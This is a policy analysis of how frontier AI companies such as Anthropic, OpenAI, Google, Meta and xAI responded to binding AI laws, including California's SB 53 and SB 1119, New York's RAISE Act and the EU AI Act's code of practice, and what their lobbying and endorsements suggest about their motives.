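SB 53's maximum fines are much lower than those proposed in SB 1047. Under SB 1047, the maximum for a first violation would have been about $10 million even for the cheapest model covered. SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation, or 0.2% of the $500 million in yearly revenue above which a company counts as a large developer, though fines for multiple violations can add up. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* describes the result as a narrower bill that satisfied some of SB 1047's critics but not all of them.

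### Anthropic's endorsement

Anthropic fully endorsed SB 53 on 8 September 2025, three days after the last major amendments, and asked the legislature to pass it. In 2024, the company had said only that SB 1047's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

Anthropic (2025) still thought the federal government should regulate frontier safety, but wrote that powerful AI "won't wait for consensus in Washington". It preferred SB 53's disclosure requirements to what it called the previous year's "prescriptive technical mandates", and approved of the bill's exemptions for smaller companies.

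Anthropic wrote that the bill would "formalize practices" that it and many other developers, including Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft, already followed. Without a law, it argued, developers of increasingly powerful models could face growing pressure to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to compete. A law that applied to all of them would remove that pressure.

The argument is self-interested, since a company that already pays for testing and disclosure gains when its rivals have to pay too. But the argument only works if the rule is binding, since a competitor can drop a voluntary promise.

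SB 53 also resembles Anthropic's 2024 proposal for SB 1047, including the 15-day deadline for reporting incidents. The law is weaker than the proposal in one respect, because it has no clause making a developer share liability if a poor safety plan contributed to a catastrophe.

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 even though it said it wanted the law to go further in some ways. It warned that a threshold based on computing power might miss some dangerous models. It also wanted developers to disclose more about their tests and safeguards, and regulators to be able to update the rules. The July version of the bill had come closer to meeting these last two requests, because it required specific detail about testing procedures and gave the Attorney General some power over who was covered.

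### OpenAI's letter

Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, wrote to Newsom on 11 August but did not mention SB 53 by name. In the letter, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025), he asked California to treat a frontier developer as compliant with state requirements once it had signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI or made a safety agreement with a relevant federal agency, such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for national security risks.

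OpenAI would have qualified immediately. It had announced a week earlier that it intended to sign the European code, and it had already committed to working with CAISI. Under the proposal, a developer would have complied by signing an agreement, without having to show that it had kept to the terms. A company could therefore have replaced a state duty backed by penalties with a voluntary agreement.

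Lehane argued that duplicate rules would burden companies without making anyone safer, and that federal agencies, unlike states, could run tests that needed classified information and national security expertise. He also warned that Chinese companies would probably ignore state laws and benefit if those laws slowed their American competitors. In a public post the next day, OpenAI (2025) added that about 1,000 AI bills were moving through state legislatures and could leave companies facing different rules in different states.

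The worry about duplication was reasonable, but the point about testing had little to do with SB 53, because the bill did not require California to test any models. Legislators also addressed part of the duplication problem in the final text by letting a developer meet its incident-reporting duty through a federal standard that the state has judged at least as strict. A developer that then breaks the federal standard also violates the California law. This is much narrower than OpenAI's proposal, since it covers only incident reports and depends on what the developer does.

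After SB 53 became law, Lehane wrote on LinkedIn that OpenAI had "worked to improve" it. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, a small non-profit that co-sponsored the bill, disagreed. *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law* (Goldman, 2025) reported his view that the letter's proposal could have exempted OpenAI and other large developers from the bill's main requirements.

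Calvin also accused OpenAI of intimidation. In August 2025, as part of its lawsuit with Elon Musk, the company had subpoenaed him and Encode and asked for his private communications about SB 53. OpenAI's Jason Kwon replied that Encode had supported Musk in that case and that OpenAI wanted to know whether a competitor was behind the group. Encode says Musk does not fund it. The subpoenas show that OpenAI was interested in what Encode had said about the bill, but they are weaker evidence of OpenAI's position on the bill than its own letter.

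A year later, Lehane (2026) wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that OpenAI "has supported" SB 53. Two weeks earlier, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) had reported for Fortune, in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, that the company lobbied against the law in 2025. The article's evidence is the campaign around the August letter, in which OpenAI tried to limit what state law would require of it. OpenAI did not publicly ask legislators to reject the bill or Newsom to veto it, so "lobbied to weaken" would be a safer description than "lobbied against".

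Lehane's claim is accurate for 2026. By July of that year OpenAI was praising California for having "established the core disclosure framework", and in August it asked the state to strengthen the law. The claim is misleading about 2025, because OpenAI was not among the bill's registered supporters and its letter had proposed a way around state requirements. In the same 2026 post, Lehane admitted that OpenAI had not previously endorsed some of four other California bills it was now backing, but he made no such admission about SB 53.

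### Google, Meta and the trade groups

Anthropic was the only large frontier developer that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed as a supporter of SB 53 in September. The committee did not list Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI or xAI as supporters or opponents.

| Developer | SB 1047 in 2024 | SB 53 before it became law |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Conditional support | Endorsed |
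| OpenAI | Opposed | No registered position; sought an alternative way to comply |
| Google, Meta | Opposed | No registered position |
| Microsoft | No recorded position | No registered position |
| xAI | Cautious support from Elon Musk | No registered position |

These absences are only limited evidence of the companies' positions. The committee's list for SB 1047 in June 2024 did not include any large developer either, and three of them later opposed that bill. But the 2025 list comes from much later in the process, two days before the final vote, and a company planning to fight the bill publicly would probably have said so by then.

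Among trade groups, the Chamber of Progress, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, the Consumer Technology Association and the Business Software Association opposed SB 53. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association opposed it unless the legislature amended it further. The committee cautioned that some groups might not have had time to reconsider their positions after the latest amendments.

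In a joint letter, the second set of groups complained that the bill singled out large companies when a small one, such as the Chinese developer DeepSeek, could build an equally dangerous model. The governor's own experts had also advised against thresholds based on a developer's size. Fixing this would have extended the law to more companies, so the complaint does not fit a simple dislike of regulation. But it could also have been a convenient way to reopen a bill that was close to passing.

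The groups also wanted the bill to state that a developer isn't responsible for a model that an unrelated company has substantially modified. They thought existing whistleblower law was sufficient and feared that hackers or foreign adversaries could obtain the confidential risk summaries. They asked for at least 60 days to correct a violation before being penalized, and objected to a $1 million fine for "a possible paperwork error". The last objection overstated the danger, since $1 million is the maximum and the amount depends on how serious the violation is.

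None of these objections was to the basic duty to publish a safety framework. In 2024 the California Chamber of Commerce had argued that the state should regulate high-risk uses of AI, not the models themselves. A year later it was arguing about deadlines, penalties and which models to cover.

### New York's RAISE Act

By September 2025, both houses of New York's legislature had passed a similar bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, but Governor Kathy Hochul had not yet decided whether to sign it. Like SB 53, it required a safety framework, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, that version gave developers 72 hours to report an incident and covered contractors as well as employees. It set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation of its transparency rules and $30 million for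 later ones, but it did not require a transparency report for each released model.

Hochul signed the act in December 2025, after she and legislators agreed on amendments that brought it closer to SB 53 and lowered the penalties. OpenAI now lists both the act and SB 53 among the state laws it has supported. It published that list after the act became law, when the act was easier to support than it had been as a contested bill.

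OpenAI's support also came with a condition. Lehane (2026), in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, argued that states should pass laws that "mirror one another" until Congress adopts a national standard, an approach he called "reverse federalism". He warned against "policy creep", meaning states adding requirements beyond a common core. That core now included independent audits, which neither the final SB 53 nor OpenAI's 2025 letter had contained. But a company that wants state laws to match has a reason to praise the RAISE Act for resembling California's law, whatever it thinks of the individual duties.

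### Did SB 53 only write down what companies already did?

Anthropic's endorsement refutes the strict claim that developers oppose every binding rule. SB 53 is binding because the state can sue a company that breaks its own framework or misleads the public about it. The first dispute came within six weeks of the law taking effect on 1 January 2026. A watchdog group accused OpenAI of violating the law when it released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex (Nolan, 2026), and OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. Before SB 53, a critic could have accused the company of breaking a promise but not an AI safety law.

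Someone who thinks developers' positions depend on whether rules are voluntary or binding could still argue that SB 53 mostly codified existing practice, so Anthropic gave up little by endorsing it. The legislature found that the major developers had already made safety frameworks "an industry best practice", and Anthropic used the same point to argue for the bill. In this weaker version of the explanation, developers accept binding rules as long as the rules don't require them to do much that is new.

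Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were already publishing frameworks and system cards before SB 53. The law went beyond their public commitments from 2023 and 2024 by requiring them to report incidents to the state and send it regular summaries of internal risks. It also added a penalty for breaking their frameworks, which they had previously only promised to follow.

That duty constrains a company less if the company can easily change its framework. Shortly before the law took effect, Anthropic wrote that the law would stop developers from abandoning their commitments "quietly". The word "quietly" matters because a developer may weaken its framework as long as it publishes the change and a justification. Less than two months after the law took effect, Anthropic dropped the pledge to pause that was central to its Responsible Scaling Policy. SB 53 did not prevent this because Anthropic keeps that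 policy separate from the framework it uses to comply with the law.

Codification also doesn't explain why the companies behaved differently. If a law is easier to accept when it matches existing practice, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft had much the same reason as Anthropic to endorse SB 53, but none of them registered support. Wiener had also described SB 1047 as codifying the industry's voluntary commitments, and that did not persuade OpenAI, Google or Meta. At most, codification made the law easier to support. Anthropic had a further reason to support it because it thought Congress would act too slowly, while OpenAI was asking California to defer to federal and European arrangements.

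Developers' positions on SB 53 are also hard to explain by the type of harm a rule addresses. The bill dealt only with catastrophic risk and was far milder than SB 1047, so if a rule's subject decided a developer's position, other developers should have endorsed it along with Anthropic.

The graded version of the voluntary-versus-binding explanation fits the evidence better. As the bill's demands fell between 2024 and 2025, Anthropic moved from conditional support to endorsement, and OpenAI, Google and Meta moved from open opposition to seeking a way around the law or registering no position. Requiring independent audits would have tested Anthropic's support more, because an outsider could have checked whether the company was following its own framework. Legislators removed that requirement days before Anthropic endorsed the bill, and restoring it was not among the improvements Anthropic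 asked for.

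## Do developers always oppose binding rules on present harms?

Developers sometimes support binding rules on present harms. In August 2026 OpenAI endorsed a California law on children's chatbots that is stricter than SB 53 in several ways, and OpenAI, Google and Meta have each backed federal legislation on deepfakes. Each endorsement is evidence against both explanations, since both predict that developers would oppose such laws. But companies and trade groups also fought several such bills.

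### Discrimination and deepfakes

Governor Jared Polis signed Colorado's AI Act in May 2024. It required companies that built or used AI systems to help decide matters such as hiring, lending or housing to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful unequal treatment by those systems. Technology trade groups opposed the act, and in August 2025 legislators postponed its start from February to June 2026. The groups' opposition does not show where individual frontier developers stood. OpenAI said in its letter on SB 1047 that it was open to state rules on hiring bias, but that did not amount to endorsing Colorado's law.

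Developers have been more supportive of laws on deepfakes. The federal Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. Platforms must remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. Google and Meta supported the act, even though it binds the large platforms they run. However, the removal duty applies to companies that host the images, not to companies whose models generated them.

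OpenAI and YouTube, which Google owns, endorsed the NO FAKES Act, a bill in Congress that would give people a right to control digital replicas of their voice and likeness. The bill would mainly hold liable those who make or distribute unauthorised replicas and platforms that fail to remove them. The maker of an AI tool would be liable only if the tool was designed primarily to produce such replicas. A general-purpose model would not normally meet that test, so OpenAI risked little by supporting the bill.

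### Two chatbot bills in 2025

Governor Newsom signed California's SB 243 on 13 October 2025. It regulates companion chatbots, AI systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. General-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT and Gemini can fit this definition, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

SB 243 requires the operator of a companion chatbot to have a protocol for conversations about suicide and self-harm, which must include referring users to crisis services. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must disclose that the chatbot is AI, remind the user to take a break at least every three hours, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images. People injured by a violation can sue for their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

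Early versions of SB 243 also required independent audits. According to a later letter from the trade group TechNet, quoted by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, legislators removed the requirement after the industry objected to the cost and to disclosing proprietary information. TechNet's account does not name any companies. OpenAI welcomed SB 243 after Newsom signed it.

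In 2026, TechNet, the California Chamber of Commerce and the Computer & Communications Industry Association opposed a bill to tighten SB 243. Among other changes, the bill would have deleted the words "institute reasonable measures" from the duty on sexual material. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the groups called the bill premature and objected to how it would interact with SB 243's right to sue. They had a point, because without the word "reasonable" even a careful operator might be sued over a single failure.

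On the day he signed SB 243, Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan. It would have barred companies from offering children any companion chatbot that was foreseeably capable of certain conduct, such as encouraging self-harm or having sexually explicit conversations. According to a California Legislature floor analysis, amendments on 5 September had already narrowed the bill by removing its whistleblower protections and its restriction on training models with children's information, and by limiting its main prohibition to companion chatbots.

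TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association opposed AB 1064. The evidence that OpenAI also opposed it comes from the office of Bauer-Kahan, who introduced the bill. Her office made the accusation two days after the veto in a press release, the California Assembly Democratic Caucus' *OpenAI Announces “Erotica” for ChatGPT Days After Lobbying Against Child Safety Legislation* (2025). Bauer-Kahan was not a neutral source, since her bill had just failed, and "lobbying against" could mean that OpenAI sought either amendments or a veto.

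Newsom wrote that AB 1064 could "unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors using these products. This was a reasonable reading. Developers cannot fully predict what a language model will produce, so few could show that theirs was not foreseeably capable of a harmful reply. The safest way to comply would have been to exclude everyone under 18. A company could therefore have opposed AB 1064 to avoid losing its younger users, while still accepting other binding rules on how it treated them.

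### The Parents & Kids Safe AI Act

On 9 January 2026 OpenAI and Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group that had sponsored AB 1064, announced that they would jointly support a California ballot measure. Common Sense Media (2026) wrote the text, which merged two competing initiatives. The measure would have required companies to establish or estimate users' ages, a practice called age assurance. It also covered parental controls, emotional dependency, simulated romance and advertising aimed at children. Companies would have undergone independent safety audits, and the state's Attorney General would have enforced the rules.

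OpenAI was therefore promoting a binding rule on a present harm seven months before it endorsed SB 1119. The measure also included audits, which the industry had resisted in SB 243. But OpenAI might have faced a different law without this measure. There was a rival initiative, and the governor had promised to work on a new bill, so a measure OpenAI had helped negotiate may have looked like the best available outcome.

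In a March 2026 open letter titled "Oppose OpenAI Writing Its Own Regulations in California", a coalition of child-safety advocates, civil society groups and technology policy organisations criticised both the measure and the way its sponsors had proposed it. Children Now, an advocacy group, found "numerous loopholes" in the text and serious limits on enforcement. OpenAI and Common Sense Media halted the campaign, and legislators used the measure's framework as a starting point for SB 1119 and a parallel Assembly bill.

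Business groups also preferred the legislature to a ballot measure, which put them closer to OpenAI's critics than to OpenAI on this issue. In an April 2026 coalition letter, the California Chamber of Commerce (2026) opposed SB 1119 unless amended but called it "an important step in the right direction". The letter said that every interested party could take part in the legislative process, whereas the ballot proposals would have limited the legislature's role.

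### How SB 1119 changed before OpenAI endorsed it

Senator Steve Padilla introduced SB 1119 in February 2026. Lawmakers named it Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents are suing OpenAI, alleging that the chatbot contributed to his death. The Senate passed the bill 39–0 in May, and legislators amended it again on 25 June, 17 August and 28 August, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1119* (2026).

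The June version required operators to assess the risks their chatbots posed to children, take reasonable steps to reduce them and undergo yearly independent audits. By default, a child could use a chatbot for no more than an hour at a time and two hours a day, and only a parent could change these limits. Public prosecutors could seek up to $5,000 per child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. An intentional violation affecting 1,000 children could therefore cost $15 million, whereas SB 53 caps its penalty at $1 million per violation. Children who suffered actual harm, or their parents, could also sue.

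At the start of July, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed no AI developer among the bill's supporters or opponents. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and five other groups opposed the bill unless it was amended, while the American Innovators Network, which represents start-ups, wanted relief from the cost of audits and yearly risk assessments.

Some of the groups' complaints identified real drafting problems. The Chamber's coalition pointed out that the bill prohibited companies from using a child's personal information for any purpose the bill did not expressly authorise, but authorised none. TechNet observed that SB 243 and SB 1119 set different rules for the same break reminders and crisis protocols. Others concerned the strength of the duties. The coalition objected that prosecutors could win punitive damages without proving harm, which resembles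 Anthropic's 2024 objection to enforcing SB 1047 before any harm had occurred. TechNet argued that a two-hour limit made little sense for a 17-year-old using a general assistant for schoolwork.

Developers argued for their own positions in private. Unnamed sources in Forlini (2026), *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift*, described the talks between OpenAI and the bill's authors as intense and occasionally heated. An OpenAI spokesperson told Forlini that Anthropic, Google, Meta and Amazon were "equally involved". Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Tried to Lobby Gavin Newsom* relays a Politico report that, in the last week, OpenAI's chief executive also tried to speak to the governor. A person familiar with the matter denied that the two men spoke directly that week, and it is unclear whether the approach affected the bill's text.

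The table compares the June version with the law that Newsom signed on 10 September.

| Subject | Version of 25 June | Signed law |
|---|---|---|
| Age assurance | Use age signals from devices and app stores | Determine every user's age, or protect all users as children |
| Risk assessment | Yearly | Before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot |
| Independent audits | Required | Required |
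| Time limits | One hour per session, two hours a day | Same |
| Memory of earlier chats | Off unless a parent consents | Off by default, with special provisions from age 16 |
| Push notifications | Off at certain hours | Off by default |
| Crisis response | Alert linked parents within 12 hours of finding a substantial risk of harm | Act on a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm |
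| Advertising in chats | Chatbots may not facilitate product advertisements | Labelled, age-appropriate advertisements allowed if they do not use the child's personal data |
| Lawsuits by families | Allowed for actual harm | Allowed in fewer situations |
| Overlap with SB 243 | Duties under both laws | Replaces SB 243's rules for known minors |

Legislators therefore weakened only parts of the bill before OpenAI endorsed it. The amendments of 28 August narrowed the right to sue, according to Gizmodo. The change on memory mattered to OpenAI, which considers memory integral to its product for teenagers, although other companies may have asked for the change too. Legislators kept the audits and time limits despite TechNet's objections. The law looks stricter than the June text on age assurance and push notifications, judging by the summary in National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion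 Chatbot Child Safety Requirements*.

The choice in the first row of the table is a burden for general-purpose products. *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) points out that an operator must apply the protections for minors to everyone if it does not determine every user's age, so adults would start with the same time limits as children.

### Who supported the final bill

OpenAI fully endorsed the bill, a binding rule on a present harm. In a letter to Newsom dated 28 August, the day of the last amendments, OpenAI (2026) wrote that it "strongly supports" the bill and listed independent audits among the provisions it favoured. It asked for no changes before signature, although it hoped that later study would "improve key provisions". In *OpenAI supports California's bill to advance youth AI safety*, posted on 31 August, the day the Assembly passed the bill, O'Leary (2026) asked Newsom to sign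 it.

OpenAI had earlier said nothing publicly about SB 1119 while negotiating over it in private. On 9 September it backed four California bills, and Lehane said a recent jump in AI capabilities had changed the company's mind on some of them. That reason fits the bill on biological threats much better than SB 1119, since Adam Raine died more than a year before the jump.

OpenAI and the social media firm Pinterest were the only companies to express public support for the bill on the day Newsom signed it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026). Taking part in the talks did not necessarily mean supporting the bill. McQue's *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (2026) reported that technology companies were trying to shape state chatbot rules to exempt some of their key products.

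Anthropic obtained a limited exemption of this kind. Forlini reported that the company had negotiated an exemption from the bill because it does not allow users under 18. But the signed law still requires an operator that excludes children to determine its users' ages or treat them all as children, and to publish a description of how it does so. Anthropic avoids the parental controls and most other duties as long as it actually keeps children out.

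### Voluntary measures for children

Developers had adopted many protections for children before SB 1119 required them. After the Raine family's lawsuit, OpenAI announced parental controls, including alerts when its system detects acute distress. Over the following year, it added age prediction and public rules on how its models should treat users under 18. These rules prohibit romantic engagement and claims that ChatGPT is human. On 18 August 2026, it launched ChatGPT for Teens, which automatically applies stricter settings to users it identifies as aged 13 to 17.

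Meta introduced parental controls with daily time limits, and xAI launched a children's mode for its chatbot Grok with content filters and PIN-protected settings. Google strengthened its content rules for teenagers using Gemini.

Like the 2024 pledge on sexual imagery, these measures fit the view that developers object to binding rules better than the view that they object to rules about particular harms. The timing complicates this reading, because many of the protections followed deaths, lawsuits and public criticism. A company that expects lawsuits has a reason to add parental controls whatever it thinks of regulation. In December 2025, 42 state attorneys general wrote to 13 companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic and xAI, urging them to adopt safeguards such as independent audits and child-safety assessments.

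### What the supported measures share

| Measure | Who carries the main duties | Developers' positions | Trade groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado AI Act | Builders and users of high-risk systems | Unclear | Opposed |
| Take It Down Act | People who publish images; platforms | Google and Meta endorsed | Not assessed |
| NO FAKES Act | People who make replicas; platforms | OpenAI and YouTube endorsed | Not assessed |
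| SB 243 | Chatbot operators | OpenAI welcomed it after signature | Opposed audits |
| AB 1064 | Chatbot operators | OpenAI opposed it, according to the bill's side | Opposed |
| Parents & Kids Safe AI Act | Chatbot operators | OpenAI endorsed | Preferred a bill in the legislature |
| SB 1119 | Chatbot operators | OpenAI endorsed; four others negotiated | Opposed the spring and June versions unless amended |

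Developers may support a bill because it puts the duties on somebody else. This explanation fits the two deepfake measures fairly well, since they mainly target people who misuse AI and platforms that host the results, although Google and Meta accepted duties for their own platforms. It doesn't fit SB 1119 or the ballot measure, because OpenAI runs ChatGPT and would have to comply itself.

OpenAI may also have supported SB 1119 because the bill codifies what the company already does. In its letter, OpenAI connects the bill to ChatGPT for Teens, which already had break reminders, parental controls and stricter defaults. But the product was only ten days old at the time, and legislators had been working on the bill for six months. OpenAI may have built the product partly in anticipation of the law. If so, the product's existence does not show that the law cost the company nothing. The bill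 also brings independent audits and the risk of lawsuits, which go beyond a product's settings. And if existing features were enough to win support, Meta and xAI would have had similar reasons to endorse the bill.

Public pressure helps explain why OpenAI in particular came forward. Opposing a law named after a teenager who had used its chatbot would have been very damaging, and the Senate's unanimous vote suggested that some version of the bill would probably pass. Pressure was also growing on the wider industry. Jefferson Public Radio's *California lawmakers conclude the legislative session* (2026) reported that the legislature passed its child-safety bills shortly after Meta announced a $17.1 billion settlement with multiple states over harm to children. *California enacts new curbs on social media for children*, a Reuters report in The Standard, connected technology companies' greater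 willingness to accept restrictions with their mounting legal problems.

Pressure alone does not explain the different responses to AB 1064 and SB 1119, since the Raine lawsuit was already public when Newsom vetoed AB 1064 in October 2025. The bills' differences also mattered commercially. AB 1064 could have pushed teenagers off ChatGPT, while SB 1119 let them stay under supervision. OpenAI praised SB 1119 for combining protections with "continued access to AI tools". Technology groups also fought AB 1709, which Newsom signed on the same day and which bars platforms from offering addictive features such as autoplay to users under 16. TechNet wanted lawmakers to enforce existing laws on parental controls instead.

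OpenAI's endorsement of SB 1119 is also hard to reconcile with the graded version of the voluntary-versus-binding explanation. SB 1119 is the more demanding law, with independent audits, prescribed default settings and a right for families to sue, all of which SB 53 lacks. Yet OpenAI endorsed SB 1119 before Newsom signed it, having tried to find a way around SB 53 the year before. The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI had become more favourable to state regulation by 2026. Even so, its support shows that a developer may accept a demanding rule on a present harm if it can keep serving the users concerned.

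## What did developers do in Europe, where the law was binding but the code was optional?

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, imposes duties on companies that offer general-purpose AI models there, such as the models behind ChatGPT and Gemini. The duties began to apply on 2 August 2025. Three weeks earlier, the European Commission, the EU's executive, had published a Code of Practice written by independent experts. Developers must show that they comply with the Act, either by signing the code and following it or in some other way.

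Europe offers a clearer test than SB 1047, SB 53 and SB 1119, which differed in date, strictness and subject. Every developer there faced the same law on the same date, and the code has separate chapters on safety and copyright. If developers' positions depend on the kind of harm, developers should sign the safety chapter and resist the copyright chapter. If their positions depend on whether a rule is binding, they should treat the two chapters alike, since both are optional and the Act applies whether or not a company signs.

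### What the law and the code require

The EU AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to document it for regulators and for companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Providers of the most advanced models must also address "systemic risks", which include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. The Act presumes that a model is among the most advanced if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in SB 53.

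The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* sets out the code's three chapters. The transparency chapter contains a standard form for documenting a model. Under the copyright chapter, signatories promise to collect only web data they can lawfully access, to obey machine-readable instructions not to crawl, and to handle complaints from rights holders, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. The safety and security chapter covers only the most advanced models and includes a safety framework.

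The two chapters only roughly correspond to catastrophic risk and present harm. The safety chapter is mostly about catastrophic risk, but it also covers manipulation and threats to fundamental rights, which can be present harms. Copyright infringement harms identifiable writers and artists now, but their loss is financial, unlike an injury to a child. Copyright rules also limit the data that developers can train on, so a company might resist them because of their cost.

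### Lobbying before the code

The Act could have left out general-purpose models. The Commission's original 2021 proposal regulated AI systems by use, with the heaviest duties for "high-risk" uses such as hiring and credit scoring. In 2022, when lawmakers were considering applying the high-risk rules to general-purpose systems, OpenAI argued to EU officials that its language model GPT-3 was not high-risk in itself, although people could use it in high-risk ways. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy proposed codes of conduct instead of binding duties for general-purpose models. Arthur Mensch, head of the French developer Mistral AI, also argued that the law should regulate applications, not the models beneath them.

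Lawmakers partly accepted OpenAI's argument. The final Act doesn't treat general-purpose models as high-risk by default, but it gives their developers separate duties. A law that covered only applications would have left most of the compliance work to the companies that deploy models, so this lobbying suggests that developers wanted fewer binding duties on themselves. It is weaker evidence about which harms they objected to regulating, because the rules under discussion covered both kinds of harm. Mistral later signed the whole code, so a company that fights a law may still cooperate once it has passed.

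Companies also tried to influence the code. Kroet (2025), in *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*, reports that large technology companies criticised the drafting and that the heads of some European companies wanted more time to comply. Google commented on drafts and considered the final version closer to Europe's economic goals than the first.

### Who signed, and what they said

Most of the large developers signed all three chapters. The table uses the Commission's list of signatories as it stood in September 2026.

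| Developer | Chapters signed | Main reason or reservation |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | All three | The code reflects its existing practices; compliance should be simpler for small firms |
| Anthropic | All three | The code builds on its Responsible Scaling Policy; rules should stay flexible |
| Google | All three | Concerned about copyright, slower approvals and trade secrets |
| Microsoft | All three | Wanted "to find a way to be supportive" |
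| Amazon | All three | None recorded |
| xAI | Safety and security only | Supports the safety rules; calls the copyright rules an over-reach |
| Meta | None | Legal uncertainty; measures beyond the scope of the Act |

Anthropic gave the most direct argument for the safety rules. It wrote that the code would set a baseline through mandatory safety frameworks that include assessments of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. It also wanted room to revise those frameworks, noting that it had changed its own policy several times in nearly two years. Anthropic expected the Act and the code to benefit Europe "if thoughtfully implemented". In 2024 it had objected to California judging a company's safeguards before any harm had occurred. The EU's law allows such judgments, but Anthropic did not repeat the objection.

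Much of OpenAI's *The EU Code of Practice and future of AI in Europe* is about expanding its business, with plans for data centres, education and national start-up funds. On safety, the company presented signing the code as a continuation of its existing work, citing its safety framework, system cards and network of outside testers. It also complained that regulation had too often taken "the limelight" in Europe. OpenAI later cited the code when it asked California to accept arrangements like it in place of state requirements.

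Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic discussed the copyright chapter in its announcement. OpenAI came closest when it asked the EU to consider how regulation affects the supply of AI's "raw materials", which it said included training data. Both companies chose to explain their signatures in terms of safety, as the harm-type explanation predicts, but they also accepted the copyright chapter.

Google was openly reluctant. In *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice*, it said it remained concerned that the Act and the code could slow the development and use of AI in Europe. Its complaint about departures from EU copyright law concerns one kind of harm, but the other problems it raised, delayed approvals and exposed trade secrets, could also result from safety rules. Google's reservations therefore don't divide neatly between catastrophic risk and present harm.

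Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said before the deadline that the company would probably sign the code but still needed to read the documents. In remarks to Reuters that the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reproduced, he welcomed the direct contact between industry and the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. His remarks show a wish to cooperate, but not what Microsoft thought of any particular duty.

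### xAI's split and Meta's refusal

xAI provides the clearest evidence in Europe for the harm-type explanation. It announced on 31 July 2025 that it supported AI safety and would sign the safety chapter, as Shah (2025), in *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*, reported. In the same statement, xAI called other parts of the Act and the code "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and the copyright provisions an over-reach. Legal force can't explain why xAI treated the chapters differently, because they were equally optional and the duties behind them equally binding.

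xAI's choice could have explanations other than the kind of harm. It also declined the transparency chapter, which is largely about documentation and addresses present harms less directly than a rule on deepfakes does. A company that wanted to protect its training data and keep details of its models private would have made the same choice. xAI's position also fits Elon Musk's cautious support for SB 1047 the year before, which makes it more likely that the company's support for safety rules was sincere.

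Meta announced that it would not sign any of the code. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, said the code created legal uncertainty and went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act". Meta could have signed the safety chapter alone, as xAI did two weeks later, so the kind of harm does not explain its refusal. Meta had signed a promise about catastrophic risk in Seoul, but it would not sign one that a regulator would use to judge its compliance with a law.

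Kaplan complained partly that the code went beyond the Act, and a company could consistently accept the Act while rejecting the code on those grounds. But the statement Kroet quotes doesn't identify the measures he considered excessive. Kaplan also said that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI" and that over-reach would hold back frontier models there, so his objection wasn't only about the wording of the code. Meta had still not signed a year later, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026).

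### How much a signature shows

The companies that signed had practical reasons to do so, even if they opposed the Act. The Commission promised signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty. Kroet reported that companies that did not sign could expect more inspections, and *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that signatories were expected to face less scrutiny and smaller fines.

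For this reason, a signature counts as an endorsement of the code but not of the law behind it. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, by contrast, it was asking legislators to create a duty that did not yet exist. The US government accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign the code. That accusation is hard to reconcile with Meta's refusal, although companies did have real incentives to sign.

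The same incentives make a refusal more informative. xAI gave up an easier way of complying with the transparency and copyright duties, and the Commission says xAI will have to demonstrate compliance by other means. Meta gave up that advantage for every chapter. The two companies that gave something up provide evidence for different explanations, xAI for the one based on type of harm and Meta for the one based on legal force.

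### Deepfake labels and delayed duties

For comparison, a second code deals with a present harm. In June 2026 the Commission published a voluntary code on marking and labelling AI-generated content, which helps companies comply with the Act's rules on deepfakes and other synthetic material. OpenAI announced its support the same day in *Supporting Europe’s work in ensuring a trustworthy AI ecosystem* (2026) and said it would comply with the requirements that apply to its products. Help Net Security reported that the Commission's first list of signatories included more than 180 organisations.

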